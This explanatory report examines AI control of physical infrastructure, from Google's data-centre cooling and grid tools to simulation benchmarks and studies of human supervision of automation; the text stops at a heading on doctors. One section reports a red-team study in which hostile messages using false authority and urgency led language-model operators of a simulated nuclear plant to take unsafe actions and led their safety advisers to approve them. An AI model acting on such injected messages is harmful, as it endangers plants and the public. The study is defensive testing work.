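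Knowing how a plant works does not help an intruder defeat a safety device that has no network connection, or stop a crew from closing a breaker by hand. Manual operation worked for a short time in Minnesota towns with a handful of sites each, but EPA says most water companies have too few staff to keep it up for long. In July 2026, CISA and its foreign partners advised owners to plan to isolate their vital systems and run them by hand or through a separate supervisory system. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, sensibly adds that local controls and safety functions must keep working when remote access is cut off.

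Attackers' motives matter as well as their abilities, and the two are hard to separate. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told TechTarget that criminals want money and gain little from hurting people, while governments have to fear retaliation. If restraint explains much of the record, a war could quickly lead to more harmful attacks even if the attackers' skills didn't improve. The FBI links the recent increase in Iranian-affiliated attacks to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

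### Attacks and intruders that go uncounted

Waterfall Security Solutions, a company that sells protection for control systems, counted 57 cyber-attacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025. The company has an interest in making the threat look large, but its count may also be too low because it covers only public cases. The attack on the smaller Polish plant would have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if CERT Polska had not known about the other attacks that day. Resetting the controllers got the plant running sooner but erased their logs, which left little evidence for even a good investigation.

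Identifying the attacker is even harder. CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, but the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). US intelligence agencies consider Iran the likely source of the Minnesota attacks, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), but Minnesota had not settled on a culprit. The British government confirmed the attack on the power plant but did not formally blame anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*.

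Counts of attacks also leave out some intruders who gain access but disrupt nothing. In February 2024 CISA and the FBI reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis, because many of its targets had little value for spying. China denies involvement. Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen accounts and tools already on the computers, so its activity looked much like an administrator's.

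At the large Polish heat and power plant, which serves almost half a million customers, CERT Polska traced suspicious activity back to March 2025, nine months before someone tried to wipe the plant's computers. Security software blocked the attempt. In Littleton, Massachusetts, Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility. The utility's managers learned of it in late 2023, when the FBI called them.

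## Where AI already controls equipment

Owners let AI control some of their equipment, mostly where a mistake would waste energy or materials rather than hurt someone. Nearly all of this AI is machine learning trained for a single task, such as setting the temperature of cooling water. Some control rooms and repair crews use language models, the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents, but mainly for advice. One well-documented AI system in Google's data centres moved from giving advice to controlling equipment between 2016 and 2018.

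### Google's cooling systems

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. In 2016 DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought two years earlier, described software that recommended settings for this equipment. Its engineers had trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted a standard measure of efficiency called power usage effectiveness:

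PUE = electricity used by the whole building ÷ electricity used by its computers

Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not push the building past its limits. The AI only made recommendations, and operators decided whether to follow them.

DeepMind reported that the site used 40 percent less energy for cooling. That reduced the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15 percent. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, the same reduction would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6 percent of total electricity.

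Two years later Google let the software change the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the operators had prompted the change, because carrying out the recommendations took too much of their time. The new system repeated four steps every five minutes:

1. Software in Google's cloud collected readings from the data centre's sensors.
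2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded combinations that it was unsure about or that broke the operators' limits, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The control system at the data centre checked that choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

The AI system acted alone within fixed limits. Operators could return control to the site's ordinary rules at any time. The system also handed back control if it broke a safety limit, and did so gradually to avoid sudden jumps. The local check on those limits did not depend on the neural networks being right, but it could catch only the mistakes that the limits covered.

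Gamble and Gao report that efficiency at launch was 12 percent better than the historical level, and about 30 percent better after nine months. Engineers had kept the system within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said in MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) that, as far as the company knew, this was the first autonomous industrial control system at such a scale. Oil refineries had used software to adjust many set points automatically for decades, so the newer feature was a model that had learned from data how the cooling plant behaved.

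### The same method in ordinary buildings

DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to run the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* and say it is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

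The AI could change 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations, and ten neural networks predicted the results of each. Where the ten predictions were far apart, the software treated the result as uncertain. It kept a combination only if, for every upper limit,

average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

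It then usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. For example, if the chilled water must not exceed 7°C, a combination with a predicted temperature of 6.8°C passes if the spread is 0.1 but fails if it is 0.3.

About one time in 20, the software instead favoured a promising combination whose outcome was less certain, provided it stayed within the limits. This variety was necessary because the old controller had behaved so consistently that networks trained on its records learned to ignore the settings and could not predict what a change would do. Such experiments are tolerable in a shopping centre but would be much harder to justify on a chlorine dosing pump.

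Writing down the limits was hard work because there were 59 on the settings and 24 on the results, and the building managers had never had to state them so exactly. Some limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Control then went back to the ordinary rules, and an operator had to flip a switch before the AI could resume.

The networks also learned to work around faulty sensors. When a chiller's thermometer read 2°F too high, the AI set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. This saved energy, but once a technician recalibrated the thermometer, the same correction would make the water too warm until the networks learned from new readings.

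Luo and colleagues tested the system for three months at each site by alternating days between the AI and Trane's controller. They left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. Energy use was 9 percent lower under the AI at one site and 13 percent lower at the other. The test is stronger than Google's comparison with past performance because conditions were similar for both controllers.

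Researchers disagree about whether Google's original system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as an example but leaves out the data centres, because public first-hand sources do not rule out ordinary predictive control, in which software uses a model to choose its next step. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes the data centres. It also lists a cooling system at sites of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, where cooling takes about 40 percent of the energy. Whether the software experiments on live equipment matters more to an owner than what it is called.

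### Electricity

Grid operators mostly use AI to predict and recommend. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. Forecasts do not control equipment, but an operator who expects too little demand may have too few power stations ready. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, concluded from its own trials that AI had great potential but that realizing it would take time.

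In 2025 California's grid operator planned a trial of Genie, a generative AI program that reads reports of planned outages, which staff had been going through by hand. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations that treats such tools as support for human operators. NERC's standards already require control rooms to have certified operators with the authority to act, so a company could not simply replace them with a program.

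Utilities also use AI to study whether the grid can supply a new customer. ThinkLabs AI (2026) reports that engineers at Southern California Edison spend an average of six hours on each request, and that a backlog extends the wait to 30 to 35 days. The company, which worked with the utility, claims that its models can process a year of hourly power flows on more than 100 circuits in under three minutes and write an engineering report in under 90 seconds. A mistake in such a study could lead to an overloaded line, but engineers have time to find it before anyone connects the customer.

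Batteries are the main exception to AI's usual role of giving advice. Tesla's Autobidder software controls when large batteries charge and discharge, including the one at Hornsdale in South Australia. The consultancy Aurecon estimated that this battery saved consumers more than A$150 million in its first two years. Most of the savings probably came from having a fast battery at all, and simpler software could have produced much of them.

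Energy suppliers also control home batteries, car chargers and heat pumps in bulk. For example, a hypothetical supplier with 100,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each could add 500 megawatts to the grid with one command. That is more than the 355 megawatts whose disconnection in Granada began the final collapse of the Iberian grid. Switching all the batteries from charging at full power to discharging at full power would be a change of 1,000 megawatts. A limit on each battery would not prevent this, because every battery would be within its own range. The supplier or grid operator also needs a limit on how fast the group's total power can change.

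### Water, waste, farms and satellites

Water companies have long used software to fill tanks when electricity is cheap, usually with conventional optimisation and demand forecasts. Sewage treatment offers larger savings because blowing air into the sewage takes a lot of electricity, but too little air kills the bacteria that break it down and sends polluted water into the river. Xylem, a supplier of water equipment, says its neural network cut the energy used for aeration by 30 percent at a plant in Cuxhaven, Germany. The bacteria respond over hours, so staff have a good chance of noticing a poor setting in time.

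At recycling plants, robots with cameras and trained image-recognition models pick items off a conveyor belt. AMP, an American manufacturer, claims its robots make up to 80 picks a minute, which is too fast for a person to approve each one. A mistake usually puts a bottle in the wrong bin, though a missed lithium battery can start a fire.

On farms, John Deere's See & Spray uses cameras to recognise weeds and opens individual nozzles above them. Deere estimated that American farmers who used it in 2024 needed 59 percent less herbicide on average. The company has also developed driverless tractors that till fields and stop if their cameras detect an obstacle. Irrigation software mostly recommends when to water, based on soil sensors and weather forecasts, but some systems also open the valves.

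Starlink satellites steer themselves away from possible collisions. SpaceX told the US communications regulator that the satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or nearly 800 a day, far too many for people to plan one by one. A satellite moves when the calculated chance of a collision passes a set threshold. This control is automatic, but it doesn't need a trained model. Two satellites that dodge without warning could move into each other's path, so operators have to share their plans.

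| Sector | Task | Degree of control | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Google cooling, 2016 | Advises | 40% less cooling energy | Owner and its AI company |
| Data centres | Google cooling, 2018 | Acts alone within limits | About 30% better efficiency | Owner and its AI company |
| Buildings | Two cooling plants | Acts alone within limits | 9% and 13% less energy | AI developers and controls supplier |
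| Electricity | Studies of new connections | Advises | Report in under 90 seconds | Supplier |
| Electricity | Hornsdale battery | Acts alone within limits | Over A$150m saved in two years, mostly by the battery itself | Consultancy |
| Sewage | Aeration | Acts alone within limits | 30% less aeration energy | Supplier |
| Waste | Sorting robots | Acts alone within limits | Up to 80 picks a minute | Supplier |
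| Food | Weed spraying | Acts alone within limits | 59% less herbicide | Supplier |
| Satellites | Collision avoidance | Acts alone within limits | 144,404 manoeuvres in six months | Operator |

All of these systems act within limits and have few ways to act. The AI in the Trane trials could only choose 12 numbers, each within a range. An owner can review the worst combinations of those numbers in advance.

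### Language models near the controls

A language-model agent is harder to confine because it can issue any command its software tools accept. An agent with access to an engineer's workstation could change a set point, but also rewrite a controller's program or delete a backup.

So far, most publicly described language models in essential services work with documents. California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant uses one to search its technical records. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes VoltWrite, a language-model tool that Dairyland Power Cooperative developed for itself and now offers to other rural electricity cooperatives. In one use, field inspectors connect to it through augmented-reality glasses, but they still do the work themselves.

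Newer projects are closer to grid operations. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to help manage the grid and support operators in real time. Under the same programme, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing AI that could advise operators during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks, according to the science news site AZoM. They plan to combine language models with built-in knowledge of physics, because language models sometimes invent answers. The tests take place in the laboratory's operations centre, and their stated aim is to help people decide.

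Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, told AZoM that operators need such tools because a data centre's demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. As in the Spanish blackout, that is too fast for operators to act on advice. Automatic controls would have to respond first, and an AI adviser could help in the minutes and hours that follow.

The agents that ThinkLabs AI describes look for future overloads on the grid and recommend remedies, including changes to which lines are connected. If a utility later let them carry out those changes, they would be controlling the grid. Siemens already sells an assistant that writes programs for industrial controllers. An engineer reviews and loads each program, so the language model doesn't operate the equipment itself, but if the engineer misses a mistake, the equipment could run the faulty program for years.

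In these examples, therefore, language models mostly advise or do office work, but this is because of how owners use them today, not because of a technical barrier. Google's cooling system went from giving advice to taking control in two years, largely because people found it tiresome to carry out good advice by hand. One obstacle for utilities is that they often cannot check afterwards what an AI did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what such a system had read, what it had done or why.

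### When the AI runs in a distant data centre

Google's controller ran in the cloud, so its commands depended on a data link. Its five-minute cycle left plenty of time for a message to cross a continent. A protective relay has to act too quickly for that, so its logic must be on site.

Suppose a water company lets a cloud AI choose the tank level at which its pump starts. If the link to the AI fails, the result depends on how the company has programmed the local controller. If the controller returns to its usual three metres, customers notice nothing. If it keeps the last setting it received, the tank may run low when demand rises in the morning. If it needs a new command for each start, the pump stops altogether. The company can test this by disconnecting the link on a quiet day.

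Like CrowdStrike's faulty update, a cloud fault can affect many customers at once. On 20 October 2025 a failure in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted thousands of online services for much of the day. Some owners of internet-connected mattresses could no longer adjust the heating, and the manufacturer then added direct control by Bluetooth. Owners of an internet-connected pump or heat pump with no local control could also be unable to adjust it during an outage.

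Stewart and colleagues point out that data centres need the grid and utilities increasingly need data centres. If telecom batteries ran out during a blackout, utilities could lose contact with an AI that was helping them restore the grid. A copy of the AI on site would avoid this, but it would require extra hardware and have to be kept up to date.

Stewart and colleagues find that many small utilities have moved to cloud services quickly because they face less regulation than large ones, but that they often lack the bargaining power to ask suppliers for changes. A young AI company could also close long before a control system it supplies is due for replacement.

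Stewart and colleagues suggest matching safeguards to the harm a mistake could do. An AI that writes energy reports for customers can be largely automatic, while one that controls grid protection may need a conventional backup and manual controls.

### Why good results prove little about emergencies

Most figures in the table come from companies that developed or sell the system. They have little reason to publish failed trials, so the average deployment probably does worse than the published ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the growing sophistication of the algorithms.

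Accurate measurements can also give a misleading picture of savings. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a building in which an advanced controller runs the heating in one room. Letting that room cool down appears to save 18 percent, or $1.83 over five days. But heat then leaks in from the neighbouring rooms, raising their heating costs by $1.21, so the building as a whole saves only 62 cents, or 1.5 percent.

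Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. Only 34 of the papers described trials that controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent rooms. The Trane trials avoided this error because they controlled the plant that cooled the entire site. But they measured only the plant's energy use, so they would have missed any extra energy used by fans elsewhere in the building. On the other hand, Trane had tuned its ordinary controller before the comparison, which made it harder for the AI to outperform it.

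Even an accurate saving says little about safety. If a system runs for a number of days without a dangerous failure, a standard statistical rule gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record, at 95 percent confidence:

highest likely rate per day ≈ 3 ÷ number of days

The AI controlled the two Trane sites for about 90 days in total. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the underlying rate could still be as high as one a month. Showing that dangerous failures happen less than once in ten years would take about 30 years of running without one, or one year at 30 sites.

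Running an AI controller at more sites gives better evidence of its reliability only if those sites experience difficult conditions. A controller could run for years at a hundred sites without ever having to handle a failed sensor, a heatwave and a power cut on the same afternoon. Luo and colleagues ran their trials mostly in mild weather, and found that the AI saved less energy when it was hot and demand was high, possibly because equipment running near its maximum leaves the AI few options. Cooling plants and power grids are also most likely to fail on hot days with high demand.

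## Experiments in which AI runs a simulated plant or power grid

In an afternoon, researchers can simulate a sensor failing during a heatwave and a power cut, a combination that might not occur at a real plant for years. They can also let an AI carry out a bad decision and see what follows, which no owner of a working plant would allow. How useful the results are to an owner depends on how closely the simulation matches the real equipment, and most of the simulations used so far are simple.

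### Scoring the plant instead of the answer

A language model can explain a grid fault convincingly and still recommend an action that makes it worse. Suppose a line rated for 100 megawatts is carrying 120, and the AI proposes moving 30 megawatts to a neighbouring line. The first line drops to 90, but if the second has the same rating and was already carrying 80, it is now overloaded at 110. A simulation would reveal the mistake by calculating the flow on every line.

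The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) uses limits of this kind. A simulated grid has a fault if a line carries more than 100 percent of its rating or a voltage falls outside 95 to 105 percent of its normal value. The tutorial's AI agent diagnoses the fault, tries a repair in the simulator, checks the limits and tries again if necessary. Its developers gave it 39 faults on three small test grids and compared it with a language model that had to propose a repair in one step, without a simulator. In one example, the agent repaired a line outage in two rounds. A real grid operator could let an agent test repairs in the same way on a computer copy of the network, but inaccuracies in the copy would make the tests less reliable.

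Other researchers have built similar checks into standard tests. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), for example, evaluates AI agents in electric power engineering with tests that a computer can run.

### From grid contests to language-model agents

In 2019, the French grid operator RTE began a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants wrote programs to keep a simulated grid running as demand changed and lines failed, mostly by changing how lines connected at substations. Many trained their programs with reinforcement learning. The 2021 contest also rewarded programs that warned of trouble early enough for a person to step in.

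Researchers still use the contest grids. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tests a controller on one from 2021, with 59 lines and 37 points of demand. While the controller runs, a safety filter checks its actions. Each test lasts 200 steps unless the grid collapses first. If a step represents five minutes, as is usual in this software, a full test covers less than 17 hours.

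Most tests of language-model agents on grids have them study the network rather than control it. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the pairs of simultaneous line failures that would overload a test grid most. A grid with 46 lines has 1,035 such pairs, and the agents could check only a limited number. A program hidden from the agents checked their reports by recalculating the physics, so a convincing explanation could not make up for a wrong answer. The agents differed in whether they found the worst pairs, whether they checked the same pair twice, and how reliably they submitted a final report. The last difference would matter in a control room, where an agent that worked out the right action but never sent the command would be no help.

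*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on invented records for 761 pieces of grid equipment, with 13.35 million hourly readings and almost 25,000 documents. The records depend on one another, so an agent has to connect evidence from several. Here, an engineer can check each answer before anyone acts on it. An agent that controlled equipment without such checks would need to be far more accurate. If it made a decision every five minutes and got 95 percent of them right, it would make about 14 mistakes a day.

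### Five language models in a nuclear control room

None of those tests included an attacker. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant and sent them hostile messages. The researchers work at AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company, and at KAERI, the country's atomic energy research institute.

Their plant is a text model with 14 measurements, such as coolant flow and pressure, and 11 subsystems. At every step a program updates the measurements and rates six safety functions as intact, degraded or lost:

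- control of the nuclear reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- disposal of that heat outside the reactor
- soundness of the cooling circuit
- soundness of the containment building
- control of radioactivity

A run ends as soon as the plant loses any of the six. No one has to judge whether the operators' messages sounded dangerous.

Five copies of the same language model run the simulated plant. One commands, two operate the reactor and turbine sides, one does minor jobs in the field, and one gives independent safety advice. Under fixed rules, minor actions take effect at once, more serious ones need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor, and some, such as bypassing a safety subsystem, are always refused.

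Another AI model wrote the hostile messages. It posed as an outside organisation, a manager, a supplier or a compromised assistant program, and used false authority, false urgency or gradual persuasion. It could send up to ten messages in a session and adapt them to the operator model's responses. To compare four operator models, Lee and colleagues then replayed 149 recorded sessions to each, with the same messages in the same order.

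| Model running the plant | Sessions that ended with a safety function lost | Share of 149 sessions | Sessions that defeated only this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |

The difference between 13 and 18 losses is too small to show which model is safest. All four models are small, so the rates don't describe the most capable systems of 2026.

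These are rates per attack session, not per day of normal running. At 10 percent per session, a plant would have about an even chance of losing a safety function over seven independent attacks, but it might run for years if nobody attacked it. Lee and colleagues give no failure rate for runs without an attacker. The missing rate matters most for sessions that begin with a coolant leak, because the operators might have mishandled some of those leaks even without a hostile message.

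### Would a second model catch the mistake?

Fifty of the 149 attack sessions defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely different weaknesses. They suggest using a panel of different models, each able to veto an action. On these figures, such a panel would have blocked all 50 attacks.

Chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If each model failed at random at its own rate, the expected number of sessions that defeated all four would be

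149 × 0.114 × 0.087 × 0.121 × 0.114 ≈ 0.02

and about 55 would defeat at least one. There are some signs of real differences. GPT-5.4 mini lost 7 of the 31 sessions that relied on false authority, for example, while Qwen3.5 lost only 2. But the researchers replayed the sessions to each model only once, so a session that defeated a model might not defeat it again. A second copy of the same model might then catch nearly as many mistakes as a different model would.

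Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their panel figure is a best case, because they did not run a panel and an attacker could target its weakest member. Even if a real panel survived all 149 sessions, its true failure rate could still be up to about 2 percent under the statistical rule used for the cooling trials.

### Safeguards that depend on the model

New attacks written for each model succeeded more often than the recorded ones. In 574 sessions per model, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 percent, although Claude Haiku 4.5 had done better than GPT-5.4 mini in the replay. Unlike a recording, a live attacker can respond to what the operators do. The recorded set also leaves out sessions with fewer than three hostile messages. Almost all losses happened within the first three, so the set probably omits many of the quickest successful attacks.

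The researchers used these new attacks to test ten optional safeguards, including checks on who sent a message and a rule that two operators must approve serious actions. With all ten switched on, GPT-5.4 mini's loss rate fell from 27.1 to 20.2 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 36.4 to 38.5 percent. One possible reason is that the safeguards detect formal action requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote harmful instructions as ordinary prose.

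The safety adviser made a larger difference. In a normally running plant with all ten safeguards on, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 15 of 72 sessions to one, but Claude Haiku 4.5's losses rose from 24 to 31. In the logs, Claude Haiku 4.5's adviser approved many requests based on false authority that GPT-5.4 mini's adviser rejected.

The improvement for GPT-5.4 mini is probably too large to be due to chance, but both increases for Claude Haiku 4.5 are small enough that they could be. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a safeguard can fail to help than that it does harm. Either way, an owner who changed the model behind a safety adviser would have to retest it.

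### When many grid operators use AI

An AI that works well for one company could still cause trouble when many companies use it. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) explores this with a mathematical model of a grid. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

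The model has two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much to use. Each wants a high payoff for itself, but all of them pay a penalty when supply and demand don't match. At each step the model picks one operator at random to reconsider its choice, and that operator selects an option with the probability

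chance of an option = e^(T × its payoff) ÷ the sum of e^(T × payoff) over all the options it considers

The higher T is, the more reliably the operator picks the best option. If there are two options and T times the difference in their payoffs is 5, the operator still picks the worse one about seven times in 1,000.

Tapia and colleagues assumed that operators without AI consider only options close to their current one, while those with AI consider every option. They varied the number of AI users and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting. With a few AI users, the grid moved towards its best overall payoff and mostly stayed there. With ten or twelve AI users of each kind, the grid improved faster at first, but more runs then fell into a much worse state and rarely recovered.

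The size of the mistakes explains the decline. In a hypothetical example, ten generators supply 100 megawatts each, and operators without AI can change their output by at most 5 megawatts a turn. If one of them cuts output by the full 5 megawatts, another can replace the lost power in a single turn. If an AI-enabled generator drops from 100 megawatts to 20, the others need 16 turns to make up the difference, and another AI user may make a mistake in the meantime. RAND's summary for general readers attributes part of the decline to operators without AI struggling to understand the others' moves, but the model does not represent such confusion. Those operators fail to compensate because they can change their output only slightly each turn.

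When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI users to nearby options as well, the decline stopped, and the grid settled at about −970,000 on the model's payoff scale, where values closer to zero are better. That was better than the bad state, at about −4.5 million, but worse than runs with a few unrestricted AI users, which averaged about −15,000. The researchers also tested AI that decided more often, lost its communications less often or chose the best option more reliably. None of these changes caused the same decline.

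The study used no real AI. The decline is a fall in total payoff, and the model cannot simulate a blackout because it does not represent overloaded lines or cascades. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the 2020 model on which they based theirs, and even their version without AI sometimes entered the bad state.

### A cold week with AI managing demand

RAND also modelled what several uses of AI could do for a power grid if they worked as intended, in *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024). According to RAND, the simulation covered one very cold week in Europe, when heating demand strained the grid.

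AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 percent. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until evening, had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing, though van Soest and colleagues say this may be due to the limits of their method. They also found that combining several uses of AI did not necessarily improve every aspect of energy security.

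The cold-week model shows how much flexible demand could be worth, but it doesn't test whether an AI would manage that demand reliably. Tapia and colleagues' model instead assumes that operators make mistakes and traces the effects. Both models matter for a company that controls thousands of heat pumps, because its ability to move a lot of demand at once increases the benefit of good decisions and the disruption caused by bad ones.

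### The US government's testbeds

Utilities can now test energy-sector AI models on two systems from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy. The older one, Mjölnir, launched in April 2026. Users upload a model that supports grid planning or operations, and Mjölnir attacks it to measure how easily an adversary can mislead it or extract private data, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

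Stormbreaker followed in July and extends this work to language models and AI agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In one, testers change one part of the set-up, such as the instructions, tools or simulated environment, and measure the effect. In the other, they make a task harder until the AI fails. Testers can also use Stormbreaker to measure how well an AI would attack control systems.

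Changing one part at a time is a suitable way to study the problem that Lee and colleagues found, because an owner could replace the model, keep the safeguards fixed and see whether the safeguards still worked. Neither announcement reports test results. Until the laboratory or its users publish some, the testbeds are evidence of how the government thinks owners should test AI, but not of how well any AI performs.

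### From the simulator to a real plant

NRT-Bench shows that outsiders can persuade a team of language models to take harmful actions. Of its findings, this is the most likely to hold in a real control room, because it depends on how the models respond to text rather than on reactor physics, and an AI operator in a real plant might well read emails and suppliers' notices. The percentages are much less likely to hold, because they would change with a different model or a more skilful attacker, and because a real reactor has separate safety systems that a text-based simulation can represent only crudely.

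The direction of RAND's result about wide freedom of action should also hold on other grids, because a large mistake is harder for others to correct than a small one on any grid. The number of AI users at which trouble starts applies only to the model. Most real power stations cannot change their output as abruptly as the model's AI users can, but batteries can.

Good performance in a simulator is the result least likely to carry over to real equipment, because a simulator contains only the faults its makers thought to include. An AI that had practised on a simulated grid where every generator followed the rules would have been poorly prepared for the Iberian blackout. Failure in a simple simulation is therefore a good reason to keep an AI away from real equipment, but success is mainly a reason to test it under harder conditions.

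An owner can do some of that testing on site by giving the AI live readings but no way to send commands, then comparing its proposals with what the operators did. This exposes the AI to real sensor faults, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to actions nobody took. Engineers can estimate some of those responses by connecting real controllers to a simulated process.

Lee and colleagues also did not test human operators, so nobody knows whether a trained crew would do better than the AI, which lost a safety function in about one attack in ten. Nuclear operators already train in full-scale simulators, so researchers could send the same hostile messages to a human crew.

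## Studies of people supervising automated systems

Owners who let software run equipment usually keep a person on hand who can take over. That person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and still know how to run the equipment. Experiments with pilots and doctors, and in simulated air traffic control, suggest that automation can weaken all three abilities, although the evidence that people lose skills permanently is mixed.

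### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest. Operators of an automated plant mostly watch for faults and take over when one occurs, but they no longer do the routine work that used to give them practice.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. She noted a concern that automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, most of whom will have retired by now, and that later generations would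 not have this experience.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took about an hour and a half to notice that theirs had failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

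Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pump can deliver 100 litres a minute to a tank and the town uses 60. If a pipe starts to leak, the controller runs the pump for longer and the tank level looks normal. Once the leak exceeds 40 litres a minute, the level falls even though the pump never stops. An operator who watched only the level would not notice the leak until then, but could have found it earlier by also checking the pump's running hours.

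### Airline pilots without their automation

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's research. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested part of that argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by putting 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and taking away their automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the on-screen steering guidance switched off. Yet when all 16 pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

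The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. None of them still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, and only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted height.

The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter in front of them went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it. But five did not compare it with the working altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

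About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5 percent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so they could not show that automation caused the errors. Their results match a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which pilots were trained and then kept from flying for four months. Those pilots' hand skills also held up much better than their memory for procedures.

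### Doctors before and after AI

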